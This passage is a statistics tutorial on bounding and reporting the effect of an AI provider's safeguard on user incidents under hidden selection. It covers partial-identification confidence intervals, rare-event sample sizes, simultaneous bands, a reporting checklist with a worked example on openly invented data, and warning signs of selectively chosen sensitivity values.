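Stoye (2007), in *More on Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, found that the general version of this result implicitly requires a very precise estimate of the range's width when that width is close to zero. Stoye (2020), in *A Simple, Short, but Never-Empty Confidence Interval for Partially Identified Parameters*, notes that this requirement is met in practice when the estimated upper bound can't fall below the estimated lower bound. Worst-case bounds and the Λ bounds are ordered this way by construction. The correction also seems fairly insensitive to the conditions assumed. *Counterfactual Evaluation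 of Peer-Review Assignment Policies* (2023) computed Imbens and Manski's intervals under two different sets of conditions, because one set was hard to verify, and got nearly identical results.

#### When the two ends can cross

Some of the provider's other bounds can cross, meaning that the estimated lower bound is above the upper one. With the pre-launch cohort and the assumptions of no harm and safer adopters, the range was +0.003 to +0.009, but the bounds would have crossed if adopters had had more incidents than non-adopters. Many methods then return an empty interval or, worse, a very short one, which looks precise even though an assumption is false.

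Stoye avoids this by computing two intervals and reporting every value that falls in either. The first usually extends 1.64 standard errors beyond each bound. The second is an ordinary 95% interval around a weighted average of the two bounds, so the result can never be empty or extremely short. For the pre-launch cohort, the first interval runs from +0.002 to +0.010 and contains the second. The method is unlikely to work for bounds that take the tightest of several limits, such as those from random invitations. Those bounds need more specialised methods.

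### More users and fewer incidents

A larger sample reduces the sampling error but does not change the bounds. The next table keeps the risks at 1.0% and 2.0% and changes only the number of users. At Λ = 1.5, the estimated range is +0.0043 to +0.016 in every row.

| Users | Incidents, adopters and non-adopters | 95% lower limit at Λ = 1.5 | Breakdown value with sampling error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
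| 1,000 | 4 and 12 | −0.009 | None |
| 10,000 | 40 and 120 | about 0 | 1.51 |
| 100,000 | 400 and 1,200 | +0.0030 | 1.82 |
| 1,000,000 | 4,000 and 12,000 | +0.0039 | 1.94 |

With 4 and 12 incidents, the standard error of the raw difference is 0.0076, ten times as large as before. The result isn't significant even if there is no hidden selection, so a sensitivity analysis has no significant result to test. The normal approximation is also poor with so few events. If the safeguard did nothing and adopters were no safer than anyone else, 4 or fewer of the 16 incidents would fall among adopters about 17% of the time.

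Having many users doesn't help if incidents are rare enough. A provider with 100,000 users and only 4 and 12 incidents has a much smaller standard error, about 0.00008, but its raw difference is only 0.0001. The standard error is again about three quarters of the difference. Providers that track very serious harms will often be in this position, and they should worry about the number of incidents before Λ.

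A tiny p-value from a very large sample is weak evidence that the safeguard works. Even very small hidden biases can seriously distort significance tests as the sample grows (*An exact adaptive test with superior design sensitivity in an observational study*, 2012). With ten million users and a useless safeguard, hidden selection of about Λ = 1.01 would bring the raw difference to the edge of significance.

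### Bands for the whole curve

A 95% limit for day 90 is valid only for day 90. If the provider tests for a difference on each day from 1 to 90, more than a third of the time it will find a significant one on at least one day, even if the safeguard is useless and there is no hidden selection. The provider needs a band, a set of limits that hold on all 90 days at once with 95% confidence.

When incidents are rare and records are complete, the provider can compute a simple lower band by subtracting 1.96 times the day-90 standard error from the lower bound on every day. At Λ = 1.5, this reduces the limit from +0.0030 to +0.0027 on day 90 and from +0.0007 to just below zero on day 30. The provider could claim a benefit by day 30 if it had chosen that one date in advance, but not as part of a claim about the whole curve.

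Readers may also want to choose the strength of hidden selection after seeing the results. To allow this, Masten and colleagues construct bands that hold for every value of c at once, and Hu and Westling construct regions that hold over both time and the strength of selection. The calculation for c can be slow. In the jobs data, the bounds took 16 seconds, but the confidence bands took an hour and a half on 12 processor cores, even for one value of c at a time. Ordinary resampling doesn't work for c because the formulas contain minimums and maximums that switch abruptly. Below Λ = 49, the provider's Λ formula has no such switch, so ordinary standard errors are fine.

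The breakdown value of 1.82 doesn't need a wider band, because it can be too high only if the limit is wrong at a single Λ, the true breakdown value, and that happens 5% of the time.

### What to report, in order

Hu and Westling divide a sensitivity analysis into four steps: derive the bounds, allow for sampling error, find the weakest hidden selection that would change the conclusion, and judge whether selection that strong is plausible. A provider's report also needs material before and after these steps.

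1. The definition of an incident, time zero, the horizon and the effect of interest, with the date on which the provider fixed them.
2. The number of users, incidents and early departures in each group.
3. How users came to have the safeguard, and which direction of selection this suggests.
4. The raw difference and the difference after adjustment for recorded traits, both with confidence intervals.
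5. The worst-case bounds.
6. Each further assumption, with the reason for it and the range it produces.
7. The sensitivity parameter, defined in words because papers use Γ for two different things, with the range at a value chosen in advance.
8. The breakdown value, with and without sampling error.
9. Every benchmark the provider calculated for that value, including the unfavourable ones.
10. How the result changes if departed users were riskier, or if the classifier missed more incidents in one group.

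For the invented data, where nobody left early, the main result could read as follows.

> We followed 100,000 users for 90 days. Before looking at outcomes, we chose the definition of an incident, the 90-day horizon and the factor of 1.5 used below. Of the 40,000 users with the stricter refusal policy, 400 (1.0%) had an incident on our service, compared with 1,200 (2.0%) of the 60,000 without it. The difference in incident-free shares was +0.010 (95% confidence interval +0.0085 to +0.0115). Users chose whether to have the policy, so some or all of this difference may reflect who chose it. With no assumption about that choice, giving everyone the policy instead of no one would change the incident-free share by between −0.592 and +0.408. If unrecorded factors changed no user's odds of having the policy by more than a factor of 1.5, the effect is between +0.004 and +0.016, with a 95% lower limit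 of +0.003. A factor of 2.0 could explain the whole difference, and after allowing for sampling error, a factor of 1.82 could. Adjusting for account age lowers these factors to 1.55 and 1.40, and the 95% lower limit at a factor of 1.5 then falls below zero. Account age alone changes the odds of having the policy by a factor of up to 2.67, although it predicts incidents only weakly. We think the policy probably helps, but hidden selection could still account for the result.

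A provider would be most tempted to leave out the sentences about account age. Without them, the paragraph would give 1.82 as the headline figure, even though the provider knows that part of the difference comes from a recorded trait.

### Signs of misuse

An analyst who reports a result as "significant at Γ = 1.75" may have chosen that value because the result stops being significant at 1.82. If the breakdown value had been 1.3, the analyst could have reported "significant at Γ = 1.25" instead. Fixing the value in advance, or plotting the range against Γ or Λ, would remove the suspicion that the value was chosen to suit the result.

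An unusual time horizon is another warning sign. If a provider reviews its safeguards every quarter but reports the effect at day 47, readers should ask for the effect at day 90. They should also ask which assumptions the provider tried and dropped, because the invented logs can produce a range entirely above zero or one that includes zero, depending on the assumptions reported.

Probably the most common fault is reporting a breakdown value without a benchmark. A statement such as "hidden selection would have to double the odds" is hard to interpret alone, because selection that strong may be unusual for a safeguard that most users leave at its default setting but could be quite ordinary for one that people have to look for in a settings menu.
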